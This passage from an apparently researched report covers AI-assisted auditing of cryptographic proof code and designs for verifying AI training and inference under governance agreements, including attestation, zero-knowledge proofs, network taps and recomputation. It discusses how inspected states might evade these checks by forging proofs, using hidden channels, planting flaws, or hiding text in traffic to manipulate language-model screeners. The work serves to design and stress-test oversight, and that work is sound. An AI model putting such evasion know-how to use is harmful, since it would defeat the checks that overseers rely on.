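- a decompiler, which rewrites the assembly code in a more readable form
- an engine that searches the code for suspicious patterns
- a Lean model of the part of Miden that executes programs

Claude had a working prototype of the editor extension within a few days. The decompiler took months and more than 100 AI-generated changes. It couldn't decompile every routine correctly, and the firm preferred no output to wrong output, so the firm limited it to a subset of programs. After each new feature, agents compared a random selection of decompiled routines with the originals, and any error became a permanent test. Claude did most of the planning and writing, and Codex reviewed the code.

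The tools found real security flaws. In one, Miden's code didn't validate a value that the prover supplied, so a malicious prover could have forged signatures in Falcon, a post-quantum scheme, and stolen money from account holders. The flaw resembles the one in OpenVM's pairing library, where the program also failed to properly check a value from the prover. Dahlgren credits the tools as a group, so it isn't clear how much the Lean model contributed to finding the Miden flaw.

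The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked correctness proofs. They cover much, but not all, of the core library, which was only part of the review. The proofs are about routines running on a model of Miden's executor, so whether they apply to the real executor depends on how closely the model matches it. They also can't show that Miden's constraints force a dishonest prover to follow the executor.

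The number of proofs is a poor measure of how much they guarantee. For the signature flaw, the useful theorem is that the routine accepts only valid signatures, whatever value the prover supplies, and that theorem would have been false. A theorem that assumed the prover had computed that value honestly might have been true, and would have counted just as much towards the total.

Trail of Bits has a commercial interest in describing the project as a success, but it has published the tools and the Lean model, so others can rerun the proofs and examine their assumptions. Readers can't check an ordinary audit report that finds no problems in a comparable way.

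### Who decides what counts as evidence

Kolozyan and colleagues recommend what they call "verified acceleration", in which language models propose specifications, tests, counterexamples and proofs. Independent analysis tools, proof kernels and experts then decide which of these count as evidence. Projects should record where each piece came from and who reviewed it, keep AI-written specifications distinct from AI-written proofs, and state which results they recheck whenever the code changes.

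By this standard, zkSecurity's theorem about its Lean circuits is good evidence, because the kernel checked the proof and people reviewed the top-level specification. There is weaker evidence that the theorem applies to Orchard's Rust code. zkSecurity's report makes both points clear, but a headline calling Orchard "formally verified" would not. More than 80% of the practitioners in the survey were at least somewhat concerned about the trusted computing base when they used formal verification tools. Auditors also reported that explaining a tool's guarantees and limits to clients often takes a lot of effort.

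Rechecking proofs can also be difficult. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a guarantee "silently" decays if nobody checks it after each change. They consider AI-written proofs a poor fit for the automated checks that developers run on every change. A small edit to a circuit can break a proof even if the circuit is still correct, and someone then has to repair the proof before the check can pass.

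AI can also write and review specifications. Language models can infer what code is for and compare a specification with a published standard line by line. Two models could also write specifications separately, and the kernel could check a proof that the two are equivalent. If the specifications disagreed, the proof would fail, and people would need to examine only the point in dispute.

An AI's review of the specification would help. The researchers write that language models "cannot establish" that a specification captures what a protocol's designers intended, but a human reviewer can't prove that either. If they mean that an AI's review is worth nothing, their position is probably slightly too strong. A specification is shorter than the code, and a good AI reviewer should catch some of the mistakes in it. In Category Labs' trials, a formal specification from the staff also helped a model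 find a flaw it had repeatedly missed in the code.

But equivalent specifications can share a mistake. In the wolfSSL test, models from different companies shared a misreading, and two specifications based on it could have matched perfectly. An AI review of a specification therefore has the same weakness as an AI audit of code.

Some questions about a specification also have no answer in the code or the standard. Only the people who need the toy range check can decide whether its limit should be 4 or 8. For Orchard, much of the answer is in Zcash's published protocol specification, so reviewers can compare the Lean version with it. Many projects have no such document. Kolozyan and colleagues suggest that those who define a protocol and those who assess its security should jointly own its specification, which should also be independently reviewed. AI can draft the specification for that review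 and point out ambiguities, but the protocol's designers still have to confirm that it describes what they want.

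## What AI governance would ask of attestations and proofs of training

Governments and AI companies may want to rely on cryptographic proofs and signed hardware statements to check claims about AI. The inspected party needs to keep its models and data secret, but the inspecting party won't take its word for what it computed. Researchers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs, chips that sign statements about their software, and sealed records that someone later checks by redoing the computation.

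### Claims an inspecting party would need to check

Some laws already depend on claims about how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report these figures themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

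To show that it stayed below a compute limit, a developer has to prove how much compute the declared training run used and that it did no undeclared work on the model. Otherwise, it could truthfully prove that the run used 9 × 10^24 operations, then use another 5 × 10^24 on the same model somewhere else.

An inspecting party may also want to know which model is running, because if outside experts tested one version for dangerous abilities, their results may not apply to a modified version. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted, judges that verifying a model's identity is within reach of current methods. The same evidence is commercially useful because a company can use it to detect tampering by its own staff.

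In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checks on declared work and checks for undeclared work. For declared work, the inspecting party needs to know that the models and outputs came from the process the inspected party described, and that they have the required properties. For undeclared work, it needs to know that the known data centres did nothing else and that there are no hidden ones. None of the designs below can find a hidden data centre, so that would take intelligence work, whistleblowers or interviews with staff.

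Totals may not be enough either. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers an agreement under which states may run only approved models and may not use them for purposes such as covert influence campaigns. A count of operations is almost no help in checking compliance with such rules, so Cankaya wants a record that identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input).

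### Attestation through confidential computing

Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It also lets the chip make an attestation, a signed statement of what code it is running. Gloria Z (2026) explains the process in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part). In outline:

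1. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip.
2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and adds the hash to a running record, so a change to any layer changes the final value.
3. The chip signs that value with a key that its fused key has certified.
4. The inspecting party's software checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the value with the one for the approved software.

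The chip measures the software that was loaded, and the manufacturer vouches for the chip. The inspector still has to find out what the software does. A training program that counted only half its operations would produce a valid attestation, and so would one that sent secret data to another server. An attestation from one machine also provides no information about an undeclared machine beside it.

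An attestation can therefore be trusted only if the chip's hardware and start-up code, the manufacturer's handling of its keys, the software that checks the signatures, and the attested program itself are all sound. Intel's earlier SGX system shows how difficult it is to secure the hardware. Ansari lists Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe among the attacks researchers found on it.

Dependence on the manufacturer is a particular problem between rival states. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that an American company had built no secret weakness into its chips, and that the US government had not obtained the company's keys. Inspecting the chips doesn't remove the need for this trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the techniques that might reveal an advanced chip's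 full structure would destroy it. Gloria Z considers this inability to audit the hardware the biggest problem with the approach.

The inspected party also has the machines in its own building. NVIDIA says attestation ensures that its newest system is "tamper-proof", but the AViD report says confidential computing typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The report's caution seems right for this use, because an inspecting party may face a government with years to take sample chips apart, whereas a cloud customer mainly worries about a prying operator.

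#### How far it reached by late 2026

Papers disagree about whether attestation works across many AI chips, mostly because the hardware has changed. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, did not yet support jobs spread over several of them. NVIDIA had announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which does support such jobs, in January. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin offering it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA has since said that the platform is in full production and that the protection covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

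A frontier training run needs far more than one rack. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,384 GPUs, which would fill about 228 of these racks. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described a way to extend confidential computing across several machines. They said that implementations still differ, standards for attestation policy have gaps, and separate components are difficult to bind into one trusted system. Without that binding, a dishonest operator could pass off a genuine report from one chip as another's. The AViD report, from May, judged existing implementations generally unsuitable for large-scale training and for the largest models.

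Attestation is closer to practical use for showing which model is running. Gloria Z writes that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already use confidential computing in private AI services. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found that none of the four providers it examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attested inference through their main developer interfaces. Ansari thinks they could do so within two or three years and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology.

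### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspecting party doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer. The inspected party publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then proves that the model with those weights produced a particular output from a particular input. Anyone can check the proof, but the check is reliable only if the circuit, the proof system and the verifier are sound.

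Making the proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya reports that a system called ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters reading 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The AViD report says that progress over the past two years has made real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Ansari's September paper, however, puts such proofs in a category that usually needs five to ten years of research.

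An inspecting party doesn't have to ask for a proof of every output, though. If a share p of the outputs break the rules and it checks n at random, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 outputs a day. Cankaya calculates that if all of them pass, the inspecting party can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's outputs broke the rules. That holds even for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, because the result depends far more on the number of checks than on fleet size.

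This calculation assumes that a check always detects a violation in a sampled output. Random sampling protects against rare violations, but if the circuit lacks a necessary constraint and a dishonest inspected party knows how to exploit the omission, all 11,000 proofs can pass, and a larger sample would not help. Sampling also covers only outputs in the records from which the inspecting party draws its sample.

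### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Training is harder to prove because the model's weights change at every step, and a run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. Another difficulty is that proof systems do exact arithmetic in a finite field, while GPUs round their results. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Earlier systems avoided the problem by proving a simplified version of the computation instead of the one the GPU performed.

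Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such costs come from how earlier systems worked and aren't unavoidable. Their design has four stages:

1. Before training, the inspected party publishes hashes of its training procedure, its dataset and the model's starting weights.
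2. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and it publishes the results. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, separately records hashes of what the machines send one another.
3. Once that record is fixed, the inspecting party picks steps and values at random.
4. The inspected party reruns those steps on its GPUs and gives the values to a zkVM, which proves that they match the published hashes and follow from one another by the declared arithmetic.

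As in Fiat–Shamir, the order matters because the inspected party must fix its values before it learns which ones it will have to justify. The zkVM runs a small public program that checks selected results instead of repeating the training. It uses eight special circuits for operations such as hashing and multiplying numbers with a GPU's rounding.

Most of the reduction in work comes from checking samples. For one training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné and colleagues estimate that sampling cuts the work from about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints to 2.6 × 10^13. They check 4,605 randomly chosen entries in each large table of results. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is below 10^-20. That chance rises to about 1% if only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and to about 63% if 0.01% are wrong.

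Small deviations matter less for a limit on total compute, since breaking the limit by a useful amount takes a lot of extra computation. Suppose a developer secretly trains on twice the declared data. Half the training steps then use data missing from the published dataset, so seven random checks would miss the fraud once in 128 times. If the developer runs extra steps, the tap records more traffic than the declared steps could produce. The proofs also include a running total of operations, which must stay below the promised limit. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit alone would cost only $15,000–25,000.

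#### How strong the case is

The inspected party's training costs would rise by an estimated 2–10%. The largest part comes from making GPUs give identical results each time, which the researchers measured at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The remaining costs are mostly estimates. Proving a single full training step for a 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. A plan with thousands of small checks and proofs of ten full steps would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

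These figures are reasonable evidence that cost needn't rule out such proofs, but nobody has yet demonstrated everything the title implies. Nobody has proved the backward pass, the step that computes how to adjust the weights, in a GPU's own arithmetic for a model with even a million parameters. Peigné and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

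The design also covers only the first phase of training for dense models, which use all their weights on every input. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each input, reinforcement learning, or training spread across several sites. Frontier developers commonly use all three, so a working version of the design would still leave out much of what a regulator would want to check.

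Peigné and colleagues say that the inspecting party would have to trust only the public checking program, the specifications of the special circuits and the soundness of the zkVM's proof system. But it would also have to trust the network tap, because without it the inspected party could publish consistent records of a training run that never happened. It would also have to trust that the code implementing the circuits matches the specifications, including in the many special cases of rounding, where mistakes are possible. Their reference zkVM, RISC Zero, has already had one critical soundness flaw. Because the same checking program would serve every model, another such flaw could undermine the evidence about every training run.

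### Recording and recomputing the work

Cankaya's design for MIRI puts taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic without interpreting it and send the hashes to the inspecting party. An optical splitter gives the inspected party an identical copy of each tap's output, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. The inspected party keeps the traffic itself in case of a challenge. The design doesn't need the manufacturer's signature or, at first, the zero-knowledge proof.

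The inspecting party later picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected party must then load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. At least three separate systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the AI work and check whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the isolated computers only if the systems agree, and it normally reveals only which hashes passed.

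Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and both need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. Each side must still trust its own system, but AI servers are too complex for that. In Cankaya's solution, a small trusted device sends the inputs to a powerful untrusted machine but withholds the answer the inspected party claimed. The machine can't fake a match to an answer it doesn't have, so in practice it has to do the computation.

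Recomputation has to reproduce the original rounding too. The inspected party therefore records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work between chips, the software versions and the number of requests it processed together. Cankaya has shown with a small model that software on other hardware can then reproduce the results exactly, though the program is an early prototype not optimised for speed.

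#### Detecting undeclared work

The inspecting party can use recorded traffic to look for hidden work as well as check declared work. In principle, everything that leaves the servers should be reproducible from what went in and what the inspected party says it ran, so any traffic that nobody can reproduce needs an explanation. Cankaya suggests filtering the power lines and jamming stray radio signals to stop the inspected party from getting results out by another route. These measures aim to keep any hidden channel below a few kilobits per second, which is more realistic than closing it completely.

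An optional test fills a machine's memory with random data and then requires the machine to return pieces of it at short notice. If the machine does so correctly and quickly enough, it has no room for a hidden model. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from a neighbouring server's over a network.

The basic design suits inference better than training. A trained model's inputs and outputs are small and cross the boundary where the taps sit, but most training traffic passes between machines inside that boundary. Monitoring this traffic requires either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on much faster internal links.

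#### Where the design could fail

A mismatch may mean that the inspected party cheated, but a stray particle flipping a bit or a bug in the replay software could also cause one. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting party treats every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse would let the other side cheat safely. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating mismatches to be negotiated. Deliberate errors could also leak secrets one bit at a time, so the two sides would need to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

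The design keeps its most exposed code small. The taps would have fixed circuits and no software. The devices that compare answers and control what leaves the room would be simple enough for formal verification. The replay and screening software would be much larger, and both sides would want to update it. It might include language models that read the recorded traffic and judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose. An attacker could hide text in that traffic to try to manipulate their judgment.

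For this larger code, Cankaya relies on several systems with different hardware and software. As with two auditors, this helps only if the systems don't share a flaw. The inspecting party can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future versions too.

Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Nobody has built a tap with fixed circuits that also removes hidden signals from network traffic, and Cankaya lists secure installation and the power supply as unsolved. Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the draft.

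### Two assessments of readiness

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for example that militaries would use AI for secret purposes and still have to submit to checks. They describe two routes, one using existing confidential computing and the other adding new hardware to data-centre networks. In both, the inspected party commits to its data, and a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, later checks the data in private.

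They prefer new network hardware to new features on AI chips because engineers might design, build and deploy it within months and could use older manufacturing methods that are easier to check. But they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of using it at scale.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence: features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They find plausible solutions to every obstacle they identify, but expect that a determined state could probably evade the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

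Although the two reports differ in tone, both describe technical verification as achievable but not ready. They share an author, Miles Brundage. Since they were published, confidential computing has made the most visible progress. The proposals for proofs of training and for recomputation have become more detailed but are not yet working systems. In September 2026, Ansari still rated none of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training* as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

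Some proposals would add a separate security chip to monitor each AI chip. According to Ansari's April paper, the designers of one such scheme recommend basing it on OpenTitan or Caliptra, whose designs anyone can inspect.

| Design | Security-critical part | How new it is | Public audit or formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Chip's start-up code, keys and signing | On sale; rack-wide version new in 2026 | Outsiders can't fully check a finished chip; Baker and colleagues list openly vetted designs as work still to do |
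| Confidential computing | Software that checks and combines attestations | Newer for racks than for single GPUs | Standards to check it against have gaps, according to Nertney and Gilson |
| Separate security chip | Open designs such as Caliptra | Designs exist; governance use needs research | Anthropic's AI-assisted testing found bugs in Caliptra |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | zkVM's constraints, lookups, proof system and verifier | Already in production | Audits missed a critical RISC Zero flaw; no zkVM verified end to end by July 2026 |
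| Zero-knowledge proofs | Circuits for GPU arithmetic and the public checking program | Proposed | No finished version to audit |
| Zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation | Network taps | Ordinary taps are on sale; suitable ones are not | Peigné and colleagues list a formally verified tap as an open problem |
| Recomputation | Devices that compare answers and control what leaves | Proposed, with precedents in arms control | None built for this use; Cankaya cites a similar research device with 3,543 lines of hardware code as small enough to verify |
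| Recomputation | Replay and screening software | Early prototypes | No finished version to audit; the design relies on independently built systems |

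## Whether AI auditing can support governance verification

The public record of AI auditing comes from code whose owners wanted to know about its flaws. Hornby, Axiom and zkSecurity reported the flaws they found, and the maintainers fixed them. If rival states used similar code to check each other, some of the people looking for flaws would benefit from not reporting them, and some of the flaws might be deliberate.

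### An opponent with its own AI auditors

Cankaya plans for a worst case in which a government and all of its country's companies secretly work together to break an agreement. They would have the companies' unreleased models as well as public ones. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). An outside auditor with only public models could miss a flaw in the checking software that the inspected party's own auditors find.

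Cankaya concedes that an inspected state can also test attacks in secret on a copy of the system and use only the ones that work reliably. Publishing the checking software lets everyone audit it but makes it easy to copy.

A state that finds a flaw may decide to keep it secret. The US government already has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes as built to weigh secrecy against safety. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main code-breaking agency, is also considering whether to require a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The report relies on two unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal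 rules. The proposals concern cryptographic algorithms and may not extend to mistakes in proof code. Even so, the published flaws may not include all the ones AI has found.

The two parties would at least have reason to report different flaws. The inspecting party wants soundness flaws fixed because they help the inspected party cheat, while the inspected party wants to fix flaws that leak its secrets. If each state inspects the other with the same software, a state that hides a soundness flaw risks that its rival has also found it and is cheating too. Both states therefore have some reason to report soundness flaws, though a state has less reason if it believes its models are better than its rival's.

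Deliberate flaws are a harder problem. As far as anyone knows, every flaw in the public record was an honest mistake. A state that wrote part of the checking software could plant a flaw after confirming that the best available AI auditors miss it. An auditor's recall on honest mistakes would not show how well it detects flaws chosen for being hard to find. The hardware experiment described earlier doesn't test this either, because its planted flaws were random one-line changes. A better trial would let skilled people test their flaws against the AI auditor before planting them. No such trial appears to have been published for cryptographic proof code.

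### Random checks and forged proofs

Suppose the inspected party falsifies 0.1% of its records, and the inspecting party checks 5,000 of them at random. By the sampling formula given earlier, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

As before, more samples won't help if the inspected party can forge proofs that pass.

Let q be the probability that the inspected party knows how to forge such proofs. The chance of catching it with n checks is then

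(1 − q)(1 − 0.999^n)

An audit can lower q but is unlikely to bring it to zero. In an earlier example, one clean review with a recall of 50% reduced the risk of a serious flaw from 20% to about 11%. If the inspected party's auditors would find half of the flaws the review missed, q is about 5.5%.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if q = 0 | Chance of detection if q = 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 59.8% |
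| 5,000 | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 94.5% |

Beyond about 5,000 checks, the inspecting party gains very little from sampling more. Halving q, perhaps with a formal proof or an audit that had different blind spots, would raise the chance of detection at 5,000 checks to 96.6%, which is higher than any amount of sampling could achieve at the original q.

Even a 94% chance of detection may seem good enough, and there is a good argument for accepting imperfect software. Cankaya adopts a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in which the opponent is willing to cheat but not to get caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. At a 94% chance of detection, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. At 50%, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. Unlike an open attacker, a secret one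 can't keep trying until something works, because it loses everything the first time it fails.

The argument is weaker if the system has a hidden flaw. The inspecting party estimated the 94% without knowing whether the inspected state has found a way to forge proofs, but that state knows. If it hasn't found one, it faces a 99.3% chance of detection, which should deter it. If it has, and the forgery has worked every time on a copy of the system, it can expect to get away with cheating. Random sampling deters cheating because nobody can know in advance which records the inspecting party will pick. To deter a state that has a working forgery, the agreement also needs checks the state can't test in advance, such as whistleblowers, foreign intelligence and later inspections with better software.

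### After someone finds a flaw

Nobody can tell whether anyone exploited the Orchard flaw before Hornby found it. A governance system could detect past exploitation if the inspected party has to keep its records. In Cankaya's design, the inspecting party could recheck old records after engineers repair the software. A state that had forged its evidence would have to find data that match the old hashes and pass the corrected check. If it produces no matching data, it fails the challenge.

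Zero-knowledge proofs would need the same arrangement. A proof alone cannot support a later investigation, because it hides the witness. The inspected party would also have to commit to the underlying data and keep it available, so that it could make a new proof with the repaired circuit. For a training run, that could mean storing copies of the model from many points in the run and guarding them for years. If the two sides keep records for longer, a cheater has to fear more future checks, but a thief could also steal more secrets.

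Zcash's developers repaired Orchard within days because enough of the people running the network installed the new software. Repairs to a governance system could be slower because both parties may have to approve a change. Cankaya suggests devices that check whether both have signed a program before running it. This stops either side from installing a harmful update without the other's approval, but it also lets a state that benefits from a flaw delay the fix.

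Meanwhile, the inspecting party has to decide whether to keep accepting evidence it no longer trusts. Zcash could stop people from using the pool, but an AI developer is unlikely to halt a $100 million training run while two governments argue over a patch. The parties could agree in advance to a deadline for approving urgent fixes, and to keep all records made before the fix so they can be rechecked. They would also need to decide what happens if one side misses the deadline.

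### Telling a malfunction from cheating

A failed check could mean cheating or a malfunction, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If a cheating state could pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions, the penalty for the rest would have to double to deter it equally well. Mistaking a malfunction for cheating is also dangerous, and Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

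In the sampling example, ordinary faults can make cheating much harder to detect. Suppose that 0.1% of honest records also fail because of hardware errors or bugs in the replay software. In 5,000 checks, an honest party will have about 5 failures on average, and a party that also falsifies 0.1% of its records will have about 10. If the inspecting party accuses only after 10 or more failures, it will wrongly accuse an honest party about 3% of the time and catch the cheater only about 54% of the time, compared with 99.3% without these faults.

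More sampling helps with this problem. With 50,000 checks, the honest party would have about 50 failures and the cheater about 100, which are easy to tell apart. But this works only if both sides know the normal failure rate. A state that planned to cheat could neglect its hardware beforehand so that later failures looked normal. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of technical error or bad intent.

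AI auditors could help test an inspected party's claim that a software bug caused a failure. If it did, running the same software on the same record should produce the same wrong result, and fixing the bug should remove that result. Each side can repeat the test on its own machines. The inspected party must show that the bug explains the particular failure, because a good AI auditor can probably find some bug in any large program.

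An honest party could still be unable to explain the failure if the cause was a random hardware fault that nobody can reproduce or a bug that its AI auditor missed. Because an auditor can miss bugs, not finding an innocent explanation is weak evidence of guilt, and a clean report is weak evidence that code is sound.

There is little public information about flaws that make honest evidence fail. Most of the flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected broke soundness, and proofs about zkVMs have also concentrated on soundness. That makes sense for a digital currency, where a forged proof can cost millions and a rejected honest one is usually a nuisance. Between rival states, a rejected honest proof could look like a treaty violation, so an audit for governance would have to search for both kinds of flaw.

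### Whose model does the audit

If the checking software is public, each side can audit it with its own models on its own machines. Neither has to show the other its model or trust the other's choice of model. A company's training code and a manufacturer's chip designs are harder to audit, because the owner won't want a rival's model to read them.

A finding is easy to share between parties that distrust each other. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes an attack that Anthropic's model found on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, and anyone can run the code to confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. The post contrasts this with the model's attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. That attack is subtler and much harder to check. Anyone can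 likewise check a forged zero-knowledge proof of a plainly false statement, no matter whose model found it.

One state can't safely rely on a clean report from another. If a state reports that its best model searched the software and found nothing, the other can't tell whether the model missed a flaw, whether the operators asked it to search properly, or whether they are hiding what it found. Each side should give weight only to clean reports from auditors that it controls or has good reason to trust. A third country's auditor could help, but both sides would have to trust that country.

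Even when both sides report honestly, their models may miss the same flaws. Models from rival countries may differ more than those of two American companies, but their developers could have trained them on much of the same public code and research. Testing both models on the same software with planted flaws could measure the overlap, but rival governments would be reluctant to reveal what their best models can't find.

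Access to the best models is also becoming a political question. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for such sensitive work in the AI industry. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Rules like these could leave an international inspection body without the strongest American models. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research anyway, which would put such a body at a greater disadvantage.

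Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards are reasonable, but they could hinder honest auditors. Confirming a soundness flaw means forging a proof, and a safeguard may not easily distinguish an auditor doing that from an attacker.

The choice of auditor would matter much less under Cankaya's design. Cankaya treats software as untrusted, even after inspection, unless it is suitable for formal verification or was made in the country that relies on it, so no AI audit could make a rival's large program trustworthy. Each state would instead write its own replay and screening software and use AI auditors to find flaws in it before its rival does. This use is closer to the publicly documented audits, in which the software's owner also wants to hear about its flaws. The two sides would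 still have to agree on the small shared parts, for which Cankaya relies on simplicity and inspection.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A code audit can't rule out physical tampering with the machine that runs the code or establish that the underlying cryptography is secure. A signature scheme with flawless code and a machine-checked proof of that code can still fail if someone finds an easier way to solve the mathematical problem its security depends on.

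AI has begun to find weaknesses of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the HAWK and AES attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company published results on lattice problems, which underlie the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The most prominent result was a new attack that would need a large quantum computer. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially as certain lattices get larger.

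CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break either standard. The standards build their lattices from blocks of size 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, while the attack's advantage would appear if the blocks grew larger. At the size in use, the attack requires vastly more computation than earlier methods, and far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

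Two days later, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 5 December. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

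The US standards agency NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this statement appears to cover only the published lattice work. The companies' assurance covers the undisclosed findings, but outsiders can't check it.

Governance designs use the same kinds of building blocks. Attestations rely on the manufacturer's signature, so a state that could forge it could produce an attestation for software that never ran. Sealed records rely on hashes, so a state that could create an innocent record with the same hash as an incriminating old one could replace the old record. Because the companies named no algorithms, the public can't tell whether their findings affect any proposed design.

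CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can replace one scheme quickly. For governance, an attestation could carry two signatures based on different problems, so that a forger would have to break both. Replacing a scheme may be harder, because manufacturers build some keys and signing functions into the chip. The parties should agree on how to replace a scheme before they rely on the hardware.

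The lattice work is also a useful precedent for reporting failed searches. Anthropic said it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack of any kind on the less structured ones. It also published theoretical results that strengthen the case for the latter. CIRG treats this combination as "meaningful evidence" that the less structured systems are secure, but it asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. The same information would make it much easier to judge code audits that find no bugs.

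### The case for using AI audits anyway

States would have to audit governance software with AI even if they distrusted the results. An opponent can use a widely available model to find the same flaws, so refusing to search would leave more for the opponent to exploit. The stwo-cairo and Orchard flaws suggest that audits should be repeated whenever the software changes or a better model comes out, and AI audits are cheap enough to repeat that often.

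Some governance components, such as the devices that compare answers, are small enough for people to read the whole design, so they suit auditing much better than a zkVM. If the two sides agree on the specification, AI can write the proof, and each side can check it with software it trusts. Neither side then has to trust the model that wrote the proof, but people still have to confirm that the proof describes the device they install.

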